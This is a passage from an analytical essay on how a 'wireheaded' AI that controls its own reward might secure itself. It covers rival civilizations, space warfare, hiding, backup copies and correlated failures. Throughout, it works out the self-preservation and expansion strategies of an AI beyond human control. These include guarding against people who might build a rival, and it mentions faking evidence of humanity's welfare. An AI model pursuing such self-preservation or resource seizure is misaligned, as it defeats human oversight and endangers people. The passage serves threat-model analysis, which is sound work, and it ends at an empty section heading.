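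It is tempting to conclude that such machines must be extremely rare, since we are here. But in a big enough universe some empty regions always remain, and observers like us could only live in those. Kipping also considers a view on which we should expect to live in the kind of universe that contains more observers. If λ is the rate at which galaxies launch the machines and k a constant, the fraction of the universe still empty is e^(−kλ). Suppose also that observers like us arise in proportion to λ. Their number is then proportional to

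λ × e^(−kλ),

which is largest when kλ = 1. At that point, the machines have filled 63% of the universe. So the same empty sky supports very different conclusions under different rules for reasoning from one's own existence, and philosophers have not agreed on the rules.

In the model, if slow machines were launched often enough to fill half the universe, the chance of any one galaxy launching them would be about one in nine million per billion years. At that rate, an expanding rival would almost certainly come from another galaxy.

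### What the searches have found

Any civilization that uses energy gives off waste heat, which telescopes can look for as infrared light. Earlier surveys could rule out only civilizations that used at least 50–80% of a galaxy's starlight, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026). Its method models each galaxy's light in detail instead of sorting galaxies by colour. In tests with artificial signals added to real galaxy data, it recovered the correct fraction of starlight used, within its stated error, at least 95% of the time. Dust in galaxies that are still forming stars can look like waste heat, so old galaxies that form few stars are the best places to search.

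*Slysh haloes* (2026) considers much colder computers, at 5 to 30 degrees above absolute zero. Existing surveys could detect such computers around stars about 33 light-years away if the computers used between a ten-millionth and a hundred-thousandth of the star's power. These limits are only a rough guide, because the surveys were not designed to look for such computers.

Short-lived civilizations would be harder to find. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) calculates that civilizations lasting 5,000 to 100,000 years could share the galaxy and never detect each other. It assumes that every Earth-like planet produces intelligent life, which Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give good reason to doubt. A civilization that dies out before it can travel also poses little threat. The searches make easily detectable neighbours unlikely, but they hardly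 constrain the possibility of a patient rival that is difficult to detect.

### Probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that an expanding rival could reach much of the universe using the resources of one star. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers more mining, so the job takes about 31 years. Magnetic guns or lasers then launch self-copying probes, which need rockets only to slow down at their destination.

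The table shows how long the swarm would need to collect enough energy to launch at least two probes towards every reachable galaxy. The probe masses include an assumed 30 grams for the part that copies itself.

| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Launch energy with a 30-gram replicator | With a 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
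| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The 30-gram replicator is very optimistic. Armstrong and Sandberg note that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into a tree that produces more acorns, but an acorn doesn't have to make computer chips. NASA's lunar factory would have weighed 100 tons and might still have needed chips from Earth. The 500-ton figures are more believable, and even with those, the times are short compared with the journey.

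Armstrong and Sandberg consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. They estimate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the furthest galaxies. That number grows exponentially with the density of dust, so ten times as much dust would require 31¹⁰, or several hundred trillion probes, for each of those galaxies. Dust would do less damage to slower probes.

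By the same calculation, rivals that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies.

### Staying small and silent

A wireheaded AI could respond to the possibility of rival civilizations by staying small and silent, arming the solar system, claiming a buffer of nearby stars, or expanding as fast as it can.

The "dark forest" idea, named after Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, is that silence makes sense if civilizations attack whatever they detect. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) argues that a harmless neighbour could quickly become dangerous, since humans went from hunting and gathering to launching interstellar probes in about 10,000 years. Game theorists have begun to study the idea formally, for example in *First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026). *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) suggests that selection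 could favour inconspicuous civilizations even if none chose to hide, but accepts that this is hard to test.

A wireheaded AI would be hard to detect because it needs so little power. A one-megawatt site uses about 3 × 10⁻²¹ of the Sun's power output, tens of trillions of times less than the smallest amount that the surveys in *Slysh haloes* could detect from 33 light-years away. The site would be easier to find from close up. If it were inside the 26-kilometre comet that could supply its hydrogen, its waste heat would warm the comet's surface to about 9.5 kelvin, a few degrees warmer than other comets far from the Sun.

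The AI also could not recall the light and radio signals that have already left Earth. Earth's air has contained oxygen for more than two billion years, which would suggest life to anyone with a good enough telescope. According to estimates cited by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, someone up to 59 light-years away could detect humanity's ordinary radio emissions, and deliberate messages could carry between 100 and 4,800 light-years. An AI that wanted to hide would do better to leave Earth and settle somewhere unremarkable, which would be a very modest form of expansion.

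Silence protects the AI only from a rival that picks its targets from a distance. The grabby aliens model predicts rivals that send probes to every star, whether or not they have detected anyone there. Such a rival might destroy the AI's comet for raw materials without learning that something lived there.

### Arming one system

Whether weapons would help depends on whether attack beats defence across such distances. Most of the arguments concern wars between galaxies. 80,000 Hours' *war in space* argues that defenders have a large advantage against projectiles moving close to the speed of light, because the attacker has to accelerate a heavy object across an enormous distance, while the defender only has to push it slightly off course with a beam of energy from nearby. Invasion ships are even less promising because, as Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*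 (2026) explains, they have to carry fuel for slowing down, and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission probe, for example, takes 35 tonnes to deliver 30 grams.

The anonymous website *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* lists nine physical objections to an essay by Beren Millidge, which argues that space warfare favors defense. One objection is that the essay is wrong by ten orders of magnitude about how laser beams spread. The website accepts that the essay's main conclusion may still be correct.

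That conclusion is much less secure between neighbouring stars. Suppose a rival turns a third of a Sun-like star's power into a laser beam with a one-micrometre wavelength that spreads as if it came from a kilometre-wide mirror. After 2.5 million light-years, about the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, the beam is less than a thousandth as intense as sunlight on Earth. After ten light-years, it is about 100,000 kilometres wide and more than ten million times as intense as sunlight on Earth. The beam itself would be the first sign of the attack, because nothing travels faster than light. Earth's orbit is predictable enough for the attacker to aim ten years ahead.

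Projectiles give some warning, but perhaps not much. If a defender can see an object at distance D that approaches at speed v, the time between the arrival of its light and the arrival of the object is

D / v − D / c,

where c is the speed of light. At half of light speed, an object seen one light-year away arrives a year after its light. At 99% of light speed, it arrives 3.7 days after. A defender on Earth could then fire a laser that met it about two days before impact, and would have to push it sideways at 40 metres per second or more. That would be cheap if the defender knew where to aim, but the object might weigh only a tonne and could steer.

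A one-tonne object at this speed would also have about twice the energy of a kilometre-wide asteroid. With Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors and launchers, a rival could launch it using less energy than its star emits in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A buried site could survive one such hit unless the object struck close by, but a rival could send thousands.

Arming the solar system therefore seems useful against a rival that is weak or attacks from very far away. It would probably fail against a neighbour that controls a whole star's output, but such neighbours seem to be very rare, based on the rate derived from Kipping's model.

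### Claiming the nearby stars

A buffer would let the AI put sensors and weapons further out. Sensors ten light-years from the Sun would give ten years' warning of a projectile at half the speed of light, but only 37 days' warning at 99%, and no warning of a laser. The number of stars to occupy grows with the cube of the distance, so doubling the warning time would require about eight times as many outposts.

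It is also hard to say how large a buffer would be enough. A forum post, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, proposes a "minimum viable defense" rule. If control of more resources can decide a war, a defender must hold enough of them to beat any weapon that someone could build from the rest. The post concerns an AI on Earth that faces a hostile AI in space, which might build a giant laser or steer a large asteroid at the planet. One reader replied that huge structures in space are fragile, so a projectile that takes few resources to build might wreck the laser from Earth. The author agreed, but answered that the attacker could build farther out.

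Taken literally, the rule sets no natural limit on the size of a buffer. Far more matter lies outside any region the AI claims, so the AI would have to keep expanding until the remaining matter was too far away to be a threat. The rule's author describes it as the product of a few hours' thought, and it assumes that a rival exists to use the unclaimed matter. But it shows how a cautious plan to occupy a few nearby stars could turn into a race. A small buffer would protect the AI well against weak newcomers, which are a minor threat, but poorly against a large civilization already on its way.

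### Racing to arrive first

Armstrong and Sandberg make the clearest argument for expanding quickly. Every civilization might be happy to leave the universe empty, but none can be sure that the others will. Each also knows that the others would see its precautions as aggression. Because launching probes takes so few resources, Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the safest choice is always to take the universe first, even if the probes only stop others from building there.

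The argument fits a wireheaded AI better than most civilizations, because such an AI has no other use for distant galaxies and no reason to mind spending resources to reach them. But the conclusion is still too strong, because the argument weighs the danger of waiting against the resources needed for the probes and omits the danger that expansion itself might create. Taking Mercury apart and surrounding the Sun with collectors would change the Sun's light, which other civilizations could notice. If they attack whatever they see expanding, the race to expand could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Armstrong and Sandberg think that a civilization could take the universe discreetly with only slightly more effort, which would reduce this danger.

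Expansion would also bring the first meeting with a rival forward. Suppose a rival's front would reach Earth in two billion years. If the AI expands at the same speed, the fronts meet about halfway, after roughly one billion years. At half of light speed, and ignoring the expansion of the universe, that would be about 500 million light-years away, far from the reward channel. That distance makes the AI very safe if defence wins at long range, but if attack wins, the AI has lost about a billion years of peace.

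### Bargaining and deterrence

A rival might also prefer an agreement. A wireheaded AI would be unusually easy to satisfy, since it could keep one comet and give up nearly everything else in the solar system. But the AI would have difficulty convincing the rival that it would never want more. An AI that always seeks a little more safety could not honestly promise this, and each exchange of messages would take years or millennia.

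*MAD with Aliens?* (2013) applies Cold War deterrence to rival civilizations. A civilization that strikes first cannot be sure of destroying all its target's weapons, so the risk of retaliation makes a preventive attack a poor strategy, even if the two sides cannot communicate peaceful intentions. By this logic, an AI could discourage attacks by hiding weapons in several places. But a wireheaded AI that has lost its last reward channel gains nothing from revenge, so a rival might not believe the threat. The AI would have to build weapons that retaliate automatically, and those could start a war by mistake.

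Some writers on AI forums argue that mere uncertainty about aliens should restrain a superintelligence. It might keep humanity alive to show any future rival that it can live with weaker beings, since destroying humanity would be irreversible and sparing it would take very few resources. The argument works best if the AI thinks its own choice is linked to the choices of other AIs that reason as it does. If it considers only what its choice would cause, it has this reason to spare humanity only if there is a real prospect that someone will notice and care. The main objection is that a distant rival could hardly check how well the humans were living, so the AI might fake the evidence.

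These arguments concern how an ideal reasoner might behave, and nobody has tested them. They also conflict, because some writers see a reason for restraint in the same uncertainty that leads others to favor seizing resources.

### How much haste rivals justify

Even if racing is the right strategy, an AI could first take some time to test its probes. In the example with the front two billion years away, an AI that waited a million years before expanding would still reach about 99.95% as far before the two fronts met. Waiting is riskier if a rival is close. In one of Hanson and colleagues' scenarios, with six hard steps and expansion at half of light speed, 1% of grabby civilizations meet another within 19 million years. If the AI stayed at home, a front that close would take roughly twice as long to reach it.

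Rivals are the only external hazard that can make rapid expansion a form of protection, because a rival takes resources that the AI could have claimed earlier and may grow stronger while the AI waits. An impact or a brighter Sun does neither, so the AI loses little by waiting until it is ready to deal with those hazards.

Rival civilizations are also the hazard with the least evidence. Data on disk failures come from company records, on solar storms from tree rings, and on impact rates from asteroid surveys, but the only evidence about rivals is the history of one planet and the fact that nobody has detected life elsewhere. The case for racing rests on four assumptions, any of which could be false: that expanding rivals exist, that they would arrive within the AI's time horizon, that they would harm a machine that needs only one comet, and that holding more territory would stop them.

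## How many copies survival requires, and how far apart

To guard against every hazard, a wireheaded AI would have to space its copies according to how far the hazards reach. The number of copies it needs would depend on how often single copies fail and how long it wants to last.

### The hazards side by side

In the table, "smallest dispersal" means the least spread that lets at least one copy survive and rebuild, assuming the AI also uses the protection listed.

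| Hazard | Average interval | Reach | Warning | Best protection | Smallest dispersal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed disk | 74 years per disk (at Backblaze in 2025) | One machine | Often none | Spare copies and quick repair | Same room |
| Fire or flood | 1,000 years per building (assumed) | One building | Minutes to days | A second site | Hundreds of kilometres |
| Extreme solar particle storm | 1,500 years | Satellites and the planet's surface | Less than an hour | Rock, and power generated on site | None |
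| Super-eruption | 17,000 years | A continent, with worldwide cooling | Probably months or more | Deep sites with stored fuel | Several continents, to save some factories |
| Asteroid over 1 km | 600,000 years | A region, with worldwide darkness | Decades, if catalogued | Deflection | Several continents |
| Asteroid over 10 km | 250 million years | The planet's surface | Decades or more | Deflection | Several continents, perhaps another world |
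| Comet over 10 km | 2.5 billion years (assumed) | The planet's surface | A year or two | Interceptors waiting in space | Several continents, perhaps another world |
| Object over 100 km | 100 billion years (extrapolated) | The whole planet | Years or more | A copy off Earth | Another world |
| Gamma-ray burst or nearby supernova | A few hundred million years | The whole star system | None for a burst | Rock | None |
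| Ageing Sun | Once, in 1.1 to 2.2 billion years or later | Earth, then the inner solar system | A billion years | Moving | Outer solar system |
| Passing star | 2.5 trillion years | One or more planets | Tens of thousands of years | Moving | Another star system |
| Expanding rival | Unknown, perhaps 200 million to 2 billion years | One star to many galaxies | None to years | Unclear | Unclear |
| Flaw that every copy shares | Unknown | Every copy | None | Varied designs and slow updates | No distance helps |
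| Vacuum decay | 10⁵⁸ years or more in the Standard Model | Everywhere | None | None | Billions of light-years |

The interval for buildings is a guess. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) found that about one in 20 data-centre operators reported a serious or severe outage in the previous three years, or roughly 1.7% a year. Buildings are destroyed less often than that, because many operators run several sites and most outages destroy nothing, so one loss per building every 1,000 years seems reasonable.

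Living things would need to spread further than machines to survive supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, because a few metres of rock can protect a buried computer from both. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* argues that settling a nearby star protects a civilization from a disaster at its home star, but that only settling a large part of the galaxy protects it from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts.

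### Why the logarithm of time is enough

Suppose the AI has N copies that fail independently, each with probability µ in a given year, and replaces lost ones before the next year starts. The chance of losing all of them in one year is then µ^N.

With µ = 0.1 and ten copies, this chance is one in ten billion, so the AI should last about ten billion years on average. But if the number of copies is fixed, they will all eventually fail. The chance that ten copies last ten billion years is 37%, and the chance that they last 100 billion years is about 0.005%.

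Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, ask how fast the number of copies has to grow for the AI to have some chance of lasting forever. If N(t) is the number of copies in year t, that chance is

(1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × …

As long as the AI always has at least one copy, this product stays above zero exactly when the yearly risks µ^N(t) add up to a finite total. Sandberg and Armstrong show that logarithmic growth is enough:

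N(t) = log_a(t), with 1 < a < 1/µ.

The yearly risk is then

µ^(log_a t) = 1 / t^b, where b = ln(1/µ) / ln(a).

Because a is smaller than 1/µ, b is greater than 1, so the yearly risks have a finite sum. Suppose b = 2, and group the years by doubling. Years 2 and 3 contribute at most 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, years 4 to 7 at most 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and years 8 to 15 at most 8 × 1/64 = 1/8. The groups after year 1 therefore add up to no more than 1, however long the AI lasts. For any other b above 1, the upper bounds still shrink by a constant factor from one group to the next, so the sum is again finite. If b were exactly 1, every group would contribute at least 1/2 and the sum would grow without limit.

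For µ = 0.1, the rule N = 2 log₁₀(t) gives b = 2. The required number of copies is 20 after ten billion years and only 40 after 10²⁰ years.

### Replacing what fails

Growth accounts for very little of the construction. On average, a fraction µ of the copies fails each year, so the AI has to build

N(t+1) − (1 − µ) N(t) = µ N(t) + [N(t+1) − N(t)]

new copies. With 20 copies and µ = 0.1, that means two replacements a year and almost no growth. Over the first ten billion years, the AI would build about 20 copies to increase the total and about 19 billion to replace losses. Durable sites and a reliable supply of parts therefore matter far more than the ability to expand.

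Sandberg and Armstrong give a different formula, in which the rate of copying falls towards 1/µ. At µ = 0.1, the AI would have to multiply its surviving copies by about ten every year. They seem to have mistaken µ for the share of copies that survive. The correct multiplier approaches 1/(1 − µ), or about 1.11. The theorem does not depend on this formula.

### Being many and being smart

An AI could also make each copy safer over time. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a risk that falls as

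µ(t) = k / t^α.

If α is greater than 1, a single copy has some chance of lasting forever, as long as its initial risk is below 1. If α is less than 1, they conclude that the number of copies must keep growing, in proportion to (1 − α) log(t). They get this result by measuring time in units that each carry the same risk, but those units get longer as the risk falls. The time allowed for replacing a lost copy therefore gets longer too.

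If the AI replaces lost copies every year, a fixed number is enough. With N copies, the risk of losing all of them in year t is k^N / t^(αN), and the sum of this risk over all years is finite whenever N is greater than 1/α. For example, suppose the risk to each copy starts at 10% a year and falls with the square root of time, so that it is 1% after 100 years and 0.1% after 10,000. Three copies would then have a 99.7% chance of lasting forever, provided that their failures stayed independent.

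*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) contrasts surviving through numbers with surviving through intelligence. A species makes many varied copies of itself, so it can survive losing most of them. A single intelligent system has to predict every danger well enough to avoid it, and its predictions must keep improving for it to have any chance of lasting forever.

Eubanks illustrates this with a game in which each turn is safe or deadly, and a player can take part or wait. Waiting is harmless, but only taking part in a safe turn extends the player's life. Suppose odd-numbered turns are safe, except for odd multiples of 999. A population survives if some members happen to skip turn 999, but a single player has to discover the exception in advance, perhaps from patterns elsewhere.

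In a game where taking part in turn 999 is fatal, a thousand identical players would all take part and die together. A wireheaded AI that kept identical copies to preserve its goal would have the same problem. A danger that fooled one copy would fool them all, so the AI would have to be smart enough to avoid it, however many copies it kept.

An intelligent system that lasts indefinitely will have to change its own program, and a change might eventually lead it to shut itself down. Eubanks points out that Alan Turing's work on the halting problem rules out a general method for determining whether an arbitrary self-modifying program will do this. Eubanks suggests lowering every such system's chance of survival by an unknown factor, based on the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. This seems unjustified, because an AI is not a random program and can reject any change it cannot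 check. Eubanks also quotes a researcher who hoped to build checking tools that work on 99.9% of human-written programs. Even a small error rate would matter to an AI that made thousands of changes, so it should change its program as rarely as possible.

### Copies that partly share their fate

The theorem's weakest assumption is that copies fail independently. In Sandberg and Armstrong's simple example of partly correlated risk, some of the copies always survive or fail together, so they count as one. If half the copies are linked this way, the AI needs 38 copies to be as safe as with 20 independent ones. Under a worse correlation, it might need the square of the independent number, or 400 copies. The required number would still grow slowly, as the square of the logarithm of time. Even if correlation raised the required number exponentially, the AI would need to add only a steady number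 of copies per year.

These results all require the risk of total loss to approach zero as the AI adds copies. Real systems are less encouraging, because machines often fail together. *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, by Ford, Labelle and colleagues, examines a year of failures in Google's storage clusters, each with 1,000 to 7,000 machines. In these clusters, 37% of machine failures happened in bursts of two or more, often because the machines shared a power supply or received the same software update. The paper also models how long a piece of data would stay available with different numbers of copies in one cluster.

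| Copies | Average time with the observed bursts | Average time if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 years | 1,400 years |
| 3 | 19,000 years | 3.7 million years |
| 4 | 380,000 years | 7.5 billion years |
| 5 | 6.6 million years | 25 trillion years |

With the observed bursts of failures, each additional copy makes the time until the data becomes unreachable 17 to 46 times as long, compared with 2,000 to 3,300 times if failures were independent. The data is usually unreachable only temporarily, so these figures don't show how long it would take to lose it for good.

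In the model, two copies in each of two data centres last about 30 million years, nearly 80 times as long as four copies in one cluster. This assumes that the data centres fail independently and that recovery between them takes a day. Faster repair helps much less when failures come in bursts. For data split into nine pieces, any six of which can restore it, cutting repair times by 90% reduced downtime by only 6%.

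Rare, large failures cause most of the harm. Nath, Yu and colleagues (2006), in *Subtleties in Tolerating Correlated Failures in Wide-area Storage Systems*, examined failure records from three networks. About 99% of the failure events were small and fairly predictable. In one test, data was unavailable 0.03% of the time whether or not the small events were included. The large events were hard to predict from past failures, so a wireheaded AI could not rely on its maintenance records to identify which sites were likely to fail together.

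Nath and colleagues also found that extra copies help much less when a fixed share of them has to survive. In a system that needed half its pieces, going from 20 pieces to 60 cut downtime by a factor of less than about three. A system that needs a majority of its copies to agree has the same problem. The AI should therefore use majority votes to catch faulty chips within a site, but let any surviving site continue alone.

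### Where the shared risk takes over

Common-mode failures put a limit on what copies can do. Let ε be the yearly chance of one. The total yearly risk is then about

ε + µ^N.

With µ = 0.1 and ε equal to one in a million, the yearly risk of losing every copy is two in a million with six copies and 1.0001 in a million with ten. An eleventh would reduce that risk by less than 0.01%. No number of copies would make the average time to total loss longer than a million years. Eubanks notes that any constant risk to the whole population makes the chance of lasting forever zero.

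Common-mode failures can dominate the overall risk even when they are rare. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from American nuclear plants to estimate that about 1.1% of failure events in a pair of motor-driven pumps disable both. The share is about 3.5% when the cause is environmental, such as debris, fire or abnormal temperatures.

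If each of two pumps fails in 1% of uses, independent failures would disable both once in 10,000 uses, while a shared cause would disable both about twice as often.

Shared failures can become rarer. Cases where a shared cause disabled a whole group of components fell from five a year in 1997–2001 to one every two years in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues point out that the rate is also harder to estimate when there are fewer cases. A well-protected AI would have the same difficulty because it would have almost no failures to learn from.

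Copies kept in separate places can still fail together if they share a fault. In October 2025, for example, a fault in the system that directs network traffic disrupted Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia for nearly 15 hours. According to *AWS outage* (Rogers, 2025), the fault took down three groups of data centres that were supposed to back one another up, but services that also ran in other regions kept working.

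Running in several regions would not have protected a service from Google's outage that June. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), engineers had installed new code one region at a time, but the faulty part never ran during that rollout. A policy with blank fields was later added to a database that copied it around the world within seconds, which triggered the faulty code and crashed the same program in every region. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) notes that Microsoft also had a multi-region outage that year, and that customers with backups in another region probably lost service too. A copy on Mars with the same code and automatic updates would also have crashed, 3 to 22 minutes later, because that is how long a signal takes to get there.

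Sandberg and Armstrong divide common-mode risks into external ones and internal ones, such as a fault in the program that detects and replaces lost copies. For internal faults, they suggest several independent management programs, with another system to replace any that fail. The number of management programs would also grow with the logarithm of time. Sandberg and Armstrong see "no further advantage in expanding the scheme" once external common-mode risks and flaws in the whole design dominate. The AI would then do better to look for shared flaws than to build another copy.

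### How rare are planet-wide disasters?

Earth's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers can only live on planets that have escaped destruction. Even if catastrophes usually destroyed planets after 10,000 years, the few observers left would see a long record of their own planet without one.

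Tegmark and Bostrom look for evidence that avoids this problem. The planets from Mercury to Neptune have all lasted about 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see much older stars. This evidence doesn't help with vacuum decay, because nobody could see a bubble of decayed vacuum before it arrived. For that risk, they use Earth's late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such bubbles were common, most surviving observers should live on planets that formed earlier. They conclude with 99.9% confidence that natural events permanently destroy or sterilize a planet like Earth no more than about once in a billion years.

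*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* replies that Earth's late formation is no evidence of the rate of planet-destroying catastrophes. If they happen at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of surviving its next four billion years as one that formed early. The objection seems right for hazards that begin only once a planet exists. It is weaker for vacuum decay, which could have destroyed a region before any planet formed there. Once in a billion years is therefore a reasonable cautious figure for natural disasters, but it doesn't cover flaws in the AI's own design.

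### The best chance of survival

Sandberg and Armstrong's theorem shows how to get some chance of lasting forever, whereas a reward-maximizing AI would want the highest chance it could get. The difference can be large. In the example with µ = 0.1 and N = 2 log₁₀(t), the chance of lasting forever is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2,

if the count starts in year 2 and N can take fractional values. Most of the risk comes early, when the AI has few copies. With eight more copies from the start, the chance of ever losing everything would fall to about one in 60 million. The AI would then have 28 copies after ten billion years instead of 20.

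Eubanks gives a similar example with disks that have a 50% chance of failing each year. Someone who starts with one disk and adds another every year has a 29% chance of keeping the data forever. Starting with ten and adding one a year raises this to 99.8%.

A settlement in space also gives more protection the sooner it becomes self-sufficient. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) uses illustrative probabilities of 1% per century for a disaster that ends human life on Earth and 90% for an off-world settlement surviving it. A settlement that is self-sufficient from the start reduces the risk of human extinction over the century by 0.9 percentage points. If it takes 30 years to become self-sufficient, the reduction is 0.63 points.

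If copies failed independently, there would be no best number of them, because one more would always help a little. The AI can only use matter inside a sphere that expands no faster than light, so the number of copies can grow at most as the cube of time. That is far faster than the theorem requires, so an AI that spread this quickly would be seeking small improvements in an already high chance of survival.

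### One site, three continents, two planets, two stars

A rough calculation shows how much each step outward could add. It uses these assumptions:

- Each site has its own spare parts and loses everything once in 1,000 years on average. Rebuilding it takes one year.
- Each planet has three sites and its own industry. A planet-wide disaster destroys all three once in a billion years, as would happen on Earth if one in four ten-kilometre impacts left the AI unable to rebuild.
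- Restoring a lost planet's sites takes 1,000 years. A passing star destroys the sites on both planets once in 2.5 trillion years.
- Restoring a lost star system's sites takes 100,000 years.
- The AI moves in time to avoid the ageing of each star.

If each of N places is lost at rate h and takes time R to restore, the AI loses all of them at a rate of about

N × h^N × R^(N−1).

For sites on three continents, the chance of losing every copy is 3 × 10⁻⁹ a year. Planet-wide disasters add 10⁻⁹, for a total of 4 × 10⁻⁹, or one loss in 250 million years. For two planets, the formula gives 2 × (4 × 10⁻⁹)² × 1,000 = 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year. Passing stars add 4 × 10⁻¹³, for an average of one loss in 2.3 trillion years. The same calculation for two star systems gives one loss in about 3 × 10¹⁹ years.

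The last three columns show the chance of losing everything within a million years, depending on how often a shared flaw destroys every copy.

| Design | Sites | Average time without a shared flaw | No shared flaw | Flaw once in a billion years | Flaw once in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 | 1,000 years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Three continents | 3 | 250 million years | 0.4% | 0.5% | 63% |
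| Two planets | 6 | 2.3 trillion years | 1 in 2.3 million | 0.1% | 63% |
| Two star systems | 12 | 3 × 10¹⁹ years | 1 in 27 trillion | 0.1% | 63% |

The calculation leaves out rivals, which might reach both star systems. It also leaves out the danger that distant copies become enemies, which Harry expects to outweigh the astronomical dangers.

Spreading across Earth brings by far the largest improvement. Adding a fourth continent would raise the average survival time from 250 million years to almost a billion, and might be much easier than building an industry on another planet. A planner with a million-year horizon could stop there if it accepted a 0.1% chance of losing everything. An agent that always wants a lower risk would expand to a second planet and then a second star, but it would still need only 12 sites in this example.

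How often the shared flaw strikes determines whether those further steps are worthwhile. For an AI on three continents, adding a second planet reduces the risk more than removing the flaw only if the flaw strikes less than once in 250 million years. For an AI on two planets, adding a second star system reduces the risk more only if the flaw strikes less than once in 2.3 trillion years. No test could confirm that a program is that reliable, so an AI that estimated its risks honestly would probably spend far more effort checking its own design than travelling to another star.

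## Whether expanding would make the reward safer

Each step outward made the reward safer in the rough comparison of designs, but that comparison counted only the hazards that expansion removes. Building and running distant copies would also create hazards, so a wireheaded AI should keep spreading only while spreading removes more risk than it adds.

### Why a little more safety always seems worth having

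Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation that if more energy can always lower the risk that asteroids, cosmic rays or people will damage the camera, the agent will want every usable joule on Earth for a "fortress" around the camera. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, this would leave people no energy for growing food.

The argument depends on a claim about the agent and a claim about the world. The first is that the agent values any reduction in risk, however small. Cohen's example is an agent that cuts a one-in-a-million risk to one in ten million. People feel that spending energy is bad, but Cohen said on the podcast Hear This Idea that it is unclear how anyone would build that feeling into an agent that only maximizes reward.

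The claim about the world is that extra energy can always be used to lower the risk. For example, a larger telescope or a spare interceptor would use energy and remove part of the remaining risk from Cohen's comet.

Bostrom's example of the agent that wants just ten paperclips supports the claim about the agent. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent checks that they meet the specification, then tests them again and again. Each test adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, quotes the reason from Bostrom's later book: a "sensible Bayesian agent" never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed.

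A designer might tell the agent to stop once it is 95% sure of success. Bostrom answers that the agent could still choose an extravagant way of reaching 95%.

Another of Bostrom's examples, closer to a wireheaded AI, is a superintelligence that cares only about one small region of space, such as its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to find better ways of protecting that region and to build stronger defences around it. With mature technology, a single successful self-copying probe could start settling much of the observable universe, if nobody else lives there. Bostrom concludes that the expansion could continue indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns.

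The reward channel is a very small region of this kind. But Bostrom's agents keep expanding only while no other action, including staying where they are, has a higher expected utility.

### Leaving with a battery

Some people in online discussions of wireheading object that the AI has no reason to conquer anything. It could take its reward button and a large battery, leave the rest of itself behind, and drift through intergalactic space, where nobody would look for it. The usual answer is that the people it left behind might build another superintelligence, which could try to seize the button. That answer fails if humans no longer threaten the AI, so the objection deserves more weight here than it usually gets.

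Intergalactic space has no volcanoes, almost no asteroids and no ageing star, and a small, cold object there would be extremely hard to find. A wireheaded AI there would mainly be at risk of its battery or reward button failing.

Suppose the AI shrinks to little more than a memory cell and a circuit that reads it, and uses about a microwatt, like a quartz wristwatch. A tonne of lithium batteries stores roughly 9 × 10⁸ joules, enough for 28 million years. However, even good long-life lithium cells lose about 1% of their charge a year while idle. If k is the rate of this loss, E the stored energy and P the power used, the battery is empty after

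T = (1 / k) × ln(1 + kE / P) ≈ 1,260 years.

A battery a thousand times as large would last only about 690 years longer. An AI that kept its 1,000 GPUs running so it could still reason would drain the one-tonne battery in 15 minutes.

Nuclear fuel lasts much longer, but the reactor and the computer both have parts that wear out. The space probe Voyager 1, launched in 1977, began to send unreadable data in November 2023 because a memory chip had failed. Engineers on Earth fixed this by moving the affected code to other parts of the memory. An AI could do the same for itself, but it would eventually run out of working memory. It would also need metres of shielding against cosmic rays, which would make its craft large and heavy.

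A journey out of the Milky Way would take far longer than a craft's spare parts could last. The craft would have to leave the solar system at hundreds of kilometres per second. At 500 kilometres per second, it would take 30 million years to travel 50,000 light-years, but a million spares in cold storage might last 14,000 years.

Sending many craft hardly helps if they can't replace one another. A million craft that each lasted 1,000 years on average would run out about as soon as the million spares. Sandberg and Armstrong's slowly growing set of copies can last indefinitely only because the surviving copies keep replacing the lost ones.

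A wireheaded AI needs much more than a battery, though the objection is right that it doesn't need a galaxy. A workable setup might be a hydrogen-rich comet carrying a fusion reactor and a factory that can make every part. A few similar comets would have to stay close enough to rebuild any that were lost. This would be a very modest form of defensive expansion.

### Copies that turn on each other

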